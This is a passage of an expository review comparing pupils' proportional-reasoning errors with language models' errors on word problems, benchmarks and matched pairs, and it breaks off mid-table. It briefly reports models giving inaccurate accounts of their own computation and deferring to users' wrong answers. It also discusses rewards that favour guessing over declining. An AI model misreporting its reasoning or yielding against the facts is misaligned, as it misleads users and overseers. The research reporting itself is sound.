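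In *'That Sounds Greek to Me!'* (2014), pupils in grades 3 to 6 received two missing-value problems printed in the Greek alphabet, which they could not read. One problem had whole-number ratios and the other did not. Third graders leaned strongly towards adding and sixth graders towards proportion, while pupils in between relied on the numbers. Results were very similar for readable problems. Since pupils had only the numbers and layout to go on in the unreadable problems, this similarity suggests that many made little use of the words in the readable ones.

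The most direct counterpart to this practice would be the mix of problems in a model's training text. Textbooks and homework sites are full of missing-value problems that call for proportion, so a model could plausibly learn the same association as a pupil. But the explanation by frequency is only an analogy until researchers count the types of problem in the training data and check whether models trained on different mixes make different errors.

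However, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) provides direct evidence that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four models as they completed arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =", focusing on neurons, the units in a network whose activity varies with the input. In the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

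Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes numbers in that range more likely as the answer. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Each such rule that applies to 226 − 68 makes 158 slightly more likely. No single rule yields that answer, but together they can make it the most likely one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

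To test whether the models depended on these rules, the researchers switched off the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. The models could still solve many of the affected sums because several unrelated rules support each answer.

The researchers also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training. The rules already accounted for most of the arithmetic performance of the earliest saved copy that was good at arithmetic, and more of the final set appeared as training went on. They found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method. In the Flemish pupils, by contrast, a habit of adding gave way to a habit of using proportion.

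This is measured evidence, but it concerns how models carry out an operation rather than how they choose one. The minus sign in "226 − 68 =" already gives the operation. A pupil who answers 90 to the track problem has chosen the wrong operation and carried it out correctly. Nikankin and colleagues show that right answers can come from many small rules without a general procedure, but not that models rely on cues to choose between adding and multiplying. The four models also date from 2021 to 2024 and answered without writing any steps.

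A comparison of measurements comes closer to the pupils' task, because the numbers alone can point the wrong way. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The number 110 favours the first length and the unit favours the second. The correct answer depends on the sign of

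D = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. In this example, with logarithms to base 10 and sizes in metres, the numbers contribute about 1.96 and the units −2. D is therefore about −0.04, and the second length is slightly larger.

The models did well when D was far from zero and much worse when it was close to zero. Sasaki and colleagues also tried to predict how strongly a model would favour one answer over the other. For one small model comparing metric lengths with D between −0.2 and 0.2, D explained only 2% of the variation in this preference, while two crude cues, which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit, explained 76%. If the model had reliably got these close comparisons right, its preference would have followed D much more closely.

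The researchers also replaced a model's internal representation of the difference between the numbers with the one from another question, and did the same for the difference between the units. The answers followed these changes more reliably than when the researchers replaced the representations of the two complete lengths. This indicates that the models work with a difference in numbers and a difference in units, and do not rely mainly on converting both lengths to a common unit first. But adding the two differences exactly is a correct way to compare lengths, as the formula shows, so the interventions alone do not establish that the models use a shortcut. That depends on how well the crude cues predict the models' preferences.

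Language models resemble pupils who go by whole-number ratios, in that a feature of the numbers influences the answer without justifying it. This effect of number cues has been measured, at least in models that give short answers. Sasaki and colleagues did not study reasoning models, whose written steps could include an explicit conversion to centimetres, and they do not rule out other mechanisms. They also did not ask models to choose between proportion and another relation.

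### Beliefs about school problems

Some of the pupils in the interviews understood the argument about width but rejected it because of what they believed about word problems. They said that a solution may use only the numbers given in the text, and the text mentioned only height. They also distrusted drawings as less exact than formulas. One pupil accepted that the figure in the drawing became nine times as large, but still said that the one in the word problem became three times as large. The eight who never changed their answer mostly relied on such beliefs.

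These beliefs make sense given pupils' experience. Most school problems contain exactly the numbers needed to solve them, and a pupil who brings in other considerations usually wastes time. The belief that every problem has a numerical answer could arise in the same way, and it might lead a pupil to write 170 seconds for John's kilometre.

The interviews are better evidence that such beliefs lead pupils to keep a proportional answer than that they lead pupils to choose it in the first place. Pupils mostly expressed these beliefs after they had answered, when the interviewer was giving them reasons to reconsider. The researchers tried to reduce the pressure to defend a first answer by stressing that pupils were free to change it. Still, some pupils may have been looking for an excuse to keep an answer they had reached for other reasons.

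For language models, the nearest counterpart is a reward for giving a definite answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or for replying that the problem cannot be solved. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. If each wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so declining is better. Training that reinforces only answers matching a stored solution works like the test without a penalty, so it does not reward a model for replying that John's time for a kilometre is impossible to know.

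This argument describes incentives and is not evidence of what models learn from them. It also explains fewer errors than the pupils' beliefs do. The track problem has a definite answer, so a grader would mark 90 wrong, and training on enough problems like it would discourage proportional errors. A reward for definite answers would encourage the error only on problems that have no exact solution. If nearly all the training problems are proportional, a model may also learn to use proportion too widely, but that would be an effect of practice rather than of pressure to give a number.

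Learners and models also differ in how researchers can study them. An interviewer can ask a pupil what counts as an acceptable solution and check whether the reply fits the pupil's behaviour. A model can also describe how it approaches word problems, but Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59 did not match its internal computation. A model's statement that every problem has a numerical answer would therefore be weak evidence that this assumption had shaped its reply.

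### When people and models make the same errors

The evidence so far comes from separate studies of people and models on different tasks. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models, 42 of them with openly available weights, problems from the same set of 433 short prompts about everyday events. Each prompt had a blank and two options. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader must decide whether Chicago is now north or south of him. It is still north, because turning around doesn't change his location. None of the prompts tested proportion, but many had the same kind of trap, a familiar situation in which the usual answer does not apply.

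People chose the expected option 71% of the time. They did better when the thing to the north was a distant city than when it was something nearby, such as a painting, although the reasoning is identical. Models tended to do worse on the same types of prompt as people. Gemma 4 12B matched people best, with a correlation of 0.89 with human results across types of prompt and question, but it was right only 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, but their answers resembled people's less because they avoided many of the common mistakes.

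Carelessness does not fully explain the human errors. When questions that a second group of participants had got wrong were repeated later in the test, the participants often made the same mistake, and some wrote justifications for it.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the resemblance in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads mattered more when they changed the relation in a prompt, such as "north of" to "south of", which alters the correct answer. Others mattered more when they changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. Switching off the heads sensitive to irrelevant details quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Switching off those sensitive to the relation affected the resemblance less than switching off heads at random.

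In Gemma, then, the human-like pattern of answers depends mainly on components that respond to the particular things a prompt mentions. The same was true on average across the 15 models the researchers checked. This is stronger evidence than matching scores, because the researchers changed the mechanism and observed the effect. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They couldn't intervene in people in a comparable way, so that conclusion rests on the similarity of the answers.

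Some of the prompts also allow a different reading, which the track problem does not. In one, a dish is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the dish gets warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", because the dish is not on the stove. When the dish was coffee, 79% of people chose "colder", but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did. The researchers take this as sensitivity to irrelevant content. But people may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, which is a reasonable guess about an incomplete story.

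Even when the error is clear, a model and a person can make it for different reasons. A model might answer 90 to the track problem because it associates three numbers and a blank with proportion, as many sixth graders seem to. But unlike the pupils in the Flemish tests, language models learn from text containing millions of other people's answers, including wrong ones. The model might also have been trained on worked solutions to similar problems that contained the same error.

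The interviews show that even among children, a shared error reveals little about how each child is thinking. Thirty-eight pupils at one school reasoned by proportion about the same kind of enlarged figure. Some gave up their answer as soon as someone mentioned the width, and others did so only after seeing rectangles. A few calculated that one rectangle had nine times the area of the other and still answered that the larger figure needed three times as much paint. The researchers could not have seen these differences in the pupils' first answers, because they appeared only when the interviewer changed what the pupils had to work with.

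## What language models do on the problems that mislead children

Researchers began giving language models problems of this kind in about 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the early studies, so those scores are out of date. The tests from 2026 use models closer to today's, but they cover everyday situations and probability more than proportion.

### Early tests

*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) includes problems on which proportional reasoning gives the wrong answer. In one, 5 printers print 5 documents in 5 minutes, and the model must say how long 15 printers take to print 15 documents. The answer is 5 minutes because each printer still prints one document, but proportional reasoning gives 15. In another, the whiskey in some barrels doubles every minute and fills them after 12 minutes,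 and the model must say when they were half full. The answer is 11 minutes, but proportional reasoning gives 6. Human-like errors emerged in language models and then disappeared in GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) separately tested how models read the text, plan the calculation and carry it out, because a total score does not show where a solver went wrong. For each step, they chose a feature that makes problems harder for children and generated 500 pairs of problems that differed in that feature. The problems were new, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

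The reading pairs state the same fact in two ways. Alice has 5 apples, and the question is how many Bob has. One version says Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice, and the other says Alice has 3 more apples than Bob. Bob has 2 apples either way, but the word "more" suggests adding. In the planning pairs, the calculation is the same but the situation differs. Children find 5 − 3 easier when Alice gives away 3 apples than when the problem compares her apples with Bob's. In the calculating pairs, only one problem involves carrying or borrowing.

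| Step | Harder version for children | Tests in which models found it significantly harder | GPT-4 Turbo, easier version | GPT-4 Turbo, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A keyword suggests the wrong operation | 20 of 23 | 90.4% | 72.4% |
| Planning | A comparison instead of a transfer | 21 of 23 | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| Calculating | The sum involves a carry | At most 1 of 23 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

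Most models therefore shared children's difficulties with reading and planning. The reading result looks like reliance on a cue, because "more" often goes with addition but does not justify it here. The errors could also arise because a solver has to reverse the comparison in the sentence about Alice to find Bob's apples, an extra step that could cause mistakes even in a model that ignores the keyword. Checking whether the wrong answers come from adding would help to separate these explanations.

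Opedal and colleagues think the training data is the most likely source of these biases. They could not inspect that data, so they looked at three public collections of word problems that the models had probably seen. Sentences whose keyword matched the operation outnumbered the others 15 to 3, and there were an estimated 260 transfer problems to 18 comparisons. This is a first step towards the count needed to explain the biases by frequency, but 18 sentences are very few and the collections are a tiny part of a model's training data.

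The calculation results do not clearly show whether carrying affects language models. GPT-4 Turbo made almost no mistakes with three-digit numbers, so there was little room for carrying to make a difference. Four small models did about 5 to 7 percentage points worse on sums with a carry when they answered immediately. However, only one of the 23 results was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

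Models do have trouble with carrying in longer sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did poorly on additions of very long numbers. Most of their errors came from misaligning the numbers or mishandling a borderline carry, where two digits add up to 9 or 10. If a model has probability p of slipping at each borderline column, its chance of getting a sum with n such columns right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per column, that chance is 90% for ten columns and 61% for fifty. These slips don't show whether the model chose the right operation, which is the difficulty in the track problem.

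### Three chatbots on the track problem

In September 2024, Memiş ran a small test, the first to directly use the Flemish researchers' problems, giving 14 questions on proportional reasoning to ChatGPT-4, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot (*Examining the potential and pitfalls of AI in problem solving*, 2025). ChatGPT-4 got 71% right, Gemini 57% and Copilot 50%. These totals are a poor measure of how often the models overuse proportionality, because several questions are ordinary proportional problems and others require reading a picture or table. Five are versions of non-proportional problems described earlier.

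| Problem | Right answer | Answer by proportion | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder with 6 rungs | 20 matches | 24 matches | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Track | 8 laps | 12 laps | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Musicians, 10 people | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Locomotive with 8 carriages | 92 m | 104 m | Right | Right | Right |
| Ages | 16 | 36 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

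In this version of the track problem, Jack and Sue run equally fast, but Jack started first and has run 4 laps when Sue has run 2. All three chatbots treated Jack as twice as fast, the same error that half of the Flemish sixth graders made.

The other wrong answers are harder to interpret. The ladder problem came with a picture, and Memiş attributes about half of all errors to incomplete use of the information given, particularly in visual questions. On one problem, Gemini reasoned correctly but calculated 12 + 4 as 22. This was almost certainly the ages problem, where 12 + 4 is the last step. The Flemish researchers ignored arithmetic mistakes, so they would have marked this answer correct.

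Memiş recorded one answer to each question from each chatbot. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on another attempt, so the table doesn't show whether a model gets the track problem wrong every time or half the time.

ChatGPT-4 did better on an old enlargement problem, Socrates' question about doubling a square's area. The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* describes how Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave the chatbot this problem and tried to lead it into doubling the side, the mistake made by the boy Socrates questioned. ChatGPT-4 avoided the mistake and used algebra. It gave Socrates' geometrical solution only after the researchers said they were disappointed that it had no "elegant and exact" answer.

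They then asked ChatGPT-4 to double the area of a rectangle while keeping its proportions. It correctly said that the diagonal would not work as it does for a square, but wrongly concluded that there was no geometrical solution. This was one conversation with an old model, but it shows that avoiding the classic error on a square does not guarantee an understanding of enlargement in general. The same was true of the Flemish teenagers who did best on squares.

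### A test with 287 word problems

Two of the psychologists behind the Flemish studies, Wim Van Dooren and Lieven Verschaffel, later helped test language models on a larger scale. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models. Each model answered every problem five times, for 7,175 answers in total.

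The researchers drew 100 problems each from SVAMP and GSM8K, two collections that computer scientists often use to test models. Another 48 came from research on mathematics education or from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The remaining 39 were classic problems that psychologists had used to see whether pupils think about the situation or just calculate. Across these sources, the researchers distinguished four types:

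- A standard problem has a right answer that follows from calculating with the given numbers.
- A contextual problem also requires knowledge of the world. If Steve has 4 planks of 2.5 m, division suggests that he can saw 10 planks of 1 m from them. He can saw only 8, because each plank leaves half a metre over.
- A weird problem has a correct calculation but an unrealistic story, such as one about unicorns in the Scottish Highlands.
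- A non-sensical problem has no meaningful answer as it stands. The best-known example says that there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asks how old the captain is.

One classic contextual problem, much like the one about John's kilometre, can lead solvers to use proportional reasoning where it doesn't apply. Sven's record for 50 m breaststroke is 54 seconds, and the question is how long he takes to swim 200 m. Proportional reasoning gives 216 seconds. Strohmaier and colleagues do not report results for this problem separately.

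The first author sorted the answers by hand into five categories, and a second person independently checked 8% of them, with good agreement.

| Category | What the model did | Types of problem for which this was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Misused the numbers, chose a wrong operation or miscalculated | None |
| Solved | Calculated with the given information without comment | Standard, weird |
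| Noticed | Remarked that something was odd but calculated anyway | Weird |
| Addressed | Adapted the problem or made a realistic assumption | Contextual, weird, non-sensical |
| Declined | Replied that there was no meaningful answer | Weird, non-sensical |

An answer classed as "solved" can therefore be a failure, such as 216 seconds for Sven or 36 for the captain's age. "Noticed" is the most interesting category for comparing models with pupils. GPT-4.1 worked out that a girl had −3 peaches, called this unusual and carried on with the calculation. A scheme with only right and wrong answers would not record that remark.

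These are the percentages of acceptable answers:

| Source of the problems | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic problems | 51.3 | 56.9 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Mathematics education | 79.2 | 84.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| GSM8K | 82.6 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| SVAMP | 78.6 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 92.4 |

The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 standard problems in all five attempts, including the PISA problems, which 15-year-olds had solved 41% of the time on average. On contextual problems, the share of answers that took the situation into account rose from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3. Non-sensical problems remained difficult, and o3 simply calculated an answer to 29% of them.

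Newer models did not improve on SVAMP because the collection is flawed. The researchers found that 9 of their 100 SVAMP problems were nonsensical and 17 were weird. o3 made no mistakes on standard problems, so all 42 of its unacceptable answers on SVAMP were to these 26 problems. Automatic scoring against SVAMP's answer key might have counted many of these answers as correct.

On one contextual problem, only one of the 25 answers was right, and it came from GPT-5. In the problem, a man wants to stretch a rope between two poles 12 m apart but has only pieces 1.5 m long. Dividing gives 8 pieces, but he needs more because the knots use up some of the rope.

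### Do models make sense of word problems?

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models "don't make sense of word problems". In their account, a person who understands a problem first pictures the situation and then works out which mathematics fits it. A model skips both steps and translates the text directly into a solution. They base this partly on the models' answers and partly on a description of how models produce text.

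The researchers' description of how models work is their weaker support. They write that a model given "three plus two is" does not calculate and has only learned that "five" usually comes next. But predicting the next word describes the model's output, and many different computations could produce that output. A system that really added 3 and 2 would also give "five" the highest probability. Using the small rules that Nikankin and colleagues found inside models is a calculation of sorts, though not the method taught in schools. That doesn't show that a model pictures a runner or a rope. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) call it controversial whether models reason as people do, and describe the models as still largely black boxes.

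The argument from architecture also cannot explain why GPT-5 gave far more acceptable answers to the classic problems than GPT-3.5-turbo, since both models produce text piece by piece. The argument would imply that GPT-5 made no sense of the problems even if it had scored 100%, so no test score could count against that conclusion.

The answers are better evidence, but they are mixed. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that a model considers the context only when it cannot solve the problem otherwise. Contextual problems fit this explanation poorly, because many of them allow an easy calculation that ignores the context. For example, a solver can simply divide Steve's 10 m of wood into ten planks. Yet o3 took the situation into account in 85% of its answers to contextual problems.

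The instructions could also explain some of the models' failures. Before each problem, the researchers told the model, "You're solving a mathematical word problem", to imitate what a pupil would know in class. Pupils in class often calculate answers that they would find absurd elsewhere. In the original French study of the captain problem, 78% of first and second graders combined the given numbers, but researchers don't conclude from this that the children cannot reason about the situation described. Strohmaier and colleagues did not test any pupils, but they expect that models still do better than pupils on these problems and that different prompts or training would improve the models' results. If different prompts do help, some of the failures reflect how the model interpreted the task.

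This defence is incomplete, because no school convention obviously explains why a model would ignore knots when it had allowed for leftover wood in other problems. Models have also had trouble with nonsensical problems in other research. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that they often treat such problems as well posed. The data therefore support a narrower conclusion than the title. Under classroom-like instructions, the best OpenAI models of 2025 usually took account of the situation, but not reliably, and their perfect scores on standard problems did not reveal this.

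### Tests from 2026

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) tested eight models on 100 short brainteasers in 20 categories, asking each question ten times. The models did best on the growth category, which includes problems where something keeps doubling. They answered 95% of these questions correctly on average, and even the small GPT-4o Mini got 80%. Tang suggests that the models had seen many classic examples, such as the lily pads that double every day until they cover a pond.

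The models did much worse, at 40%, on questions with an unstated physical requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where the car is needed. Two older models scored zero, so the other six must have averaged about 53%. Each category has only five questions, and Tang did not test people on them. The contrast still suggests that a trap's familiarity may affect models' accuracy more than the amount of mathematics involved, since doubling is harder to explain to a child than the need to bring the car.

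Proportional reasoning is one of the habits that mislead people in probability, so probability problems offer a closer parallel to the school studies. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight pairs of models from eight companies on 50 ordinary textbook exercises and 20 problems chosen because the intuitive answer is wrong. One model in each pair wrote out its reasoning and the other did not. Average accuracy was 96% on the ordinary exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84%.

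The gap shows that success on textbook exercises does not carry over to counterintuitive problems, but intuition may not have caused all of the errors. The two sets contain different problems, and the counterintuitive ones may be harder in other ways. Avena and colleagues also did not report how many of the wrong answers were proportional.

The researchers also added a wrong answer to each counterintuitive problem, presented as the user's opinion. This lowered accuracy by 11% relative to the original score. When the wrong answer came with an argument that another model had produced in earnest, accuracy fell by 34%, and every model did worse. In the Flemish interviews, many pupils kept their wrong answer even after hearing good arguments for the right one, whereas the models were often too easy to persuade. A model that changes its answer after a hint may therefore be deferring to the user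 without understanding the hint.

There seem to be no published results yet for the models released in late 2026 on the towels, musicians, enlargement or track problems. The three chatbots made their errors on the track problem more than two years ago, and current models may not repeat them. A correct answer from a current model would still be weak evidence of sound reasoning, because these problems are now well known.

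### Why famous problems stop being informative

A test problem is useful when solvers who reason and solvers who take shortcuts tend to answer it differently. Suppose a model that follows the relations in the text answers 40 to the track problem in 95% of attempts, and a model that relies on cues gives that answer in 10%. If both kinds of model seemed equally likely beforehand, an answer of 40 makes the first kind 9.5 times as likely as the second.

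Suppose instead that the second model saw the track problem and its solution during training, and answers 40 in 90% of attempts. An answer of 40 then multiplies the odds that a model is of the first kind by only 95/90, or about 1.06, so this correct answer provides almost no evidence of reasoning.

Famous trick problems are especially prone to contamination because people like to explain them. A textbook exercise may appear online with only an answer, but the lily pad problem usually appears with an explanation of why the obvious answer is wrong. A model can learn that explanation along with the answer, and then seem to have resisted the intuitive answer.

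To measure how much models depend on familiar versions of a problem, Avena and colleagues rewrote well-known probability paradoxes as different stories with the same mathematical structure. With one exception, models were almost perfect on the originals, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the rewritten versions. Some of this drop may come from the new stories being longer or more confusing. But some of the stronger models recognised the original problem in the new story, which would make the drop understate how much they depend on familiar versions.

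One of their problems goes further and reverses the right answer. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants the sheep that is worth a fortune. The host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, opens a door and reveals the ordinary one.

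The contestant should now stay, as the three equally likely cases show:

- If the first choice hides the valuable sheep, the host can only reveal the ordinary one.
- If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half of the time.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it.

What the contestant sees is therefore twice as likely in the first case as in the second, and impossible in the third, so the first door has the valuable sheep with probability 2/3. Several models nevertheless recommended switching, the famous answer to the original problem.

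In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects with older models. They collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese, mostly classic puzzles, and changed a condition in each so that it needed a completely different solution. In one, two cars drive away from each other instead of towards each other, and the question is still when they will meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%.

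Models may take the altered condition for a typing error, but this explains little of the average drop. The assumption would be reasonable, since people who ask when two cars will meet usually mean that the cars are approaching each other. However, when Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the wording literally, the drop shrank only from 52 to 47 points. In a similar test, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) reports average accuracy of only 12.5% after a well-known doubling problem was changed to one about constant daily growth. Models that still used doubling there were over-correcting.

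In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) found that newer reasoning models clearly outperform other language models, but their performance still varies strongly between versions of a simple problem with the same structure and difficulty. The researchers suggest that models may look stronger than they are because test problems leaked into their training data.

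Having a problem in its training data does not guarantee that a model will answer it correctly. The track problem had been in print for three decades when all three of Memiş's chatbots got it wrong. ChatGPT-4 could describe Plato's passage about the square in detail, yet began with a different solution. When a problem is in the training data, a correct answer is hard to interpret because the model may have either recalled it or worked it out.

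To check for recall, Strohmaier and colleagues rewrote the 20 PISA problems with new stories but the same mathematics, and o3 solved all of the new versions too. Memory of the published texts therefore cannot explain its perfect score. The researchers did not rewrite the classic problems about planks, ropes and captains, some of which have been in print since 1980, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 51.3% to 80.0% on those problems came from better reasoning and how much from growing familiarity with them.

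## Matched pairs: testing whether an answer depends on the structure of the problem

A solver that always adds would get full marks on a test made up only of problems like the one about Ellen and Kim, which is why the tests for children include proportional problems too. Many tests of language models have no such controls. Tang's BrainBench has 100 trick questions and no ordinary versions to compare them with. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. A model that had merely learned to avoid the convenient option would also answer "sail", and would go wrong only if the errand didn't require the boat, such as paying a bill at the dock. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the best English score on BrainBench, 80.3%, but without ordinary versions of the questions,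 we can't tell how much of that score comes from such a habit.

### A pair built from the track problem

Matched pairs remove this flaw. Changing the first sentence of the track problem produces one:

- Ellen and Kim run equally fast around a track, but Ellen started later.
- Ellen and Kim started running around a track together, but Kim runs three times as fast.

In both versions, Kim has run 15 laps when Ellen has run 5, and the task is to find how many Kim has run when Ellen has run 30. The answer is 40 in the additive version and 90 in the proportional one. Fernández and colleagues used pairs like this with Spanish pupils, but in their proportional versions pupils were told only that one person "loads faster" or "skates faster" and had to assume that both kept a steady pace. The words "three times as fast" make that assumption unnecessary, but they also reveal the factor.

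A solver can respond to the pair in four ways, if 40 and 90 are the only answers it gives.

| Additive version | Proportional version | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | Changes method when the relation changes |
| 40 | 40 | Always adds |
| 90 | 90 | Always uses proportion |
| 90 | 40 | Uses each method in the wrong place |

A test with only the additive version gives the first two solvers the same mark.

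Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, summarise such results with two rates. The first, p_A, is how often the solver uses the special method where the problem calls for it, and p_R is how often it uses that method where the problem does not. The letters stand for "active" and "removed", because the second version removes the fact that made the special method necessary. In the track pair, the special method is adding. Selectivity is the difference between the rates, and balanced accuracy is the average of the solver's accuracy on the two versions:

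S = p_A − p_R

balanced accuracy = (p_A + (1 − p_R)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Suppose a model adds in 95% of its attempts at the additive version and 35% of its attempts at the proportional one. Its selectivity is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and its balanced accuracy is 1.60 / 2 = 0.80. Testing only the additive version would give an accuracy of 0.95, which is 0.15 higher than the balanced accuracy. A model that always adds has p_A = p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as for coin-flipping.

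Subtracting balanced accuracy from p_A shows where the difference comes from:

p_A − balanced accuracy = (p_R − (1 − p_A)) / 2

This is half the difference between the rate of over-correction (0.35) and the rate of failing to use the special method when it is needed (0.05). A one-sided test therefore gives too high a score to a solver that over-corrects more often than it falls for the trap, and too low a score to a solver with the opposite tendency. For example, with p_A = 0.60 and p_R = 0.10, balanced accuracy is 0.75, and the one-sided score is 0.15 too low.

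The two rates still don't show how many pairs the solver gets completely right. In the first example, it is wrong on 5% of the additive problems and 35% of the proportional ones. If these errors fall in different pairs, 60% of pairs are completely right, and if they overlap as much as possible, 65% are. The minimum equals S unless S is negative, but the range can be much wider. With p_A = 0.70 and p_R = 0.30, the range is 40% to 70%.

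Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show that similar accuracies on two versions of the same problems can hide inconsistent answers. Their problems describe a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and ask whether one person is in front of another. A second version turns some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them, which leaves the answer unchanged. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the first versions and 72.0% on the second, but it got both versions right in only 54.6% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.9%.

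These pairs test whether the answer stays the same after an irrelevant change, whereas the track pair tests whether it changes after a relevant one. A thorough test needs both, because a model whose answers change with any rewording could seem to be responding to the sentence about speed. Written reasoning makes answers much more consistent. On lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time without reasoning and 99.4% of the time at its high reasoning setting.

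### When a third kind of answer is possible

The formula (1 + S) / 2 gives balanced accuracy only if a solver who doesn't add uses proportion correctly. A solver that writes its own answer can also miscalculate, misread the problem or decline to answer. Suppose a model adds on 80% of the additive problems and 10% of the proportional ones, and gives some other wrong answer to 20% of the proportional ones. Its selectivity is 0.70, so the formula gives 0.85. But the model solves only 70% of the proportional problems, so its actual balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75. The formula is too high by half the rate of these other wrong answers. Selectivity still measures how far the choice to add depends on the problem, but researchers should report accuracy separately, along with the rate of each kind of answer.

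Sometimes the right answer is that the facts in the problem contradict each other. If Ellen and Kim started together and run equally fast, Kim cannot have run 15 laps when Ellen has run 5. A solver who answers 40 or 90 to that version has not noticed the contradiction.

Small reasoning models do badly on contradictions of this kind in competition problems. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) tested models on 164 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions to which other researchers had added a contradiction. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen3.5-4B reached its length limit in 79% of attempts without declining to answer. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would treat these two failures as the same, although only giving the original answer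 suggests that the model ignored the new premise.

Qwen3.5-4B also detected contradictions somewhat less often in problems whose wording was more predictable to it, although problem length explains part of this association. The researchers take predictability as a sign of familiarity. Contradictory problems also need solvable controls, because a model that labeled every problem impossible would pass a test containing only contradictory ones.

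### The car wash problem

The most detailed use of matched pairs with language models began with a joke question that people shared on social media in February 2026. Someone wants a clean car, lives 50 metres from a car wash, and can't decide whether to walk or drive there. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The short distance is a cue for walking, much as three numbers and a blank are a cue for proportion. Unlike the track problem, this question leaves out the decisive fact, so the solver has to supply it.

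Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a test by Opper, a company that provides access to many models. Only 11 of the 53 models answered "drive" on a single attempt, and only five did so on all ten attempts in a second round. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose "drive". Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer the first time, but for an absurd reason. Its explanation was that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so driving 50 metres pollutes less. In the second round, all ten of its answers repeated this argument but concluded that the user should walk.

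Li and colleagues examined the problem more closely in seven models whose weights are public, which let them read off the probability that a model gives to each possible answer. They calculated a score,

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. A model that took account of where the car has to be would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance.

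| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Shortest distance at which it favours driving, car wash | The same, coffee shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
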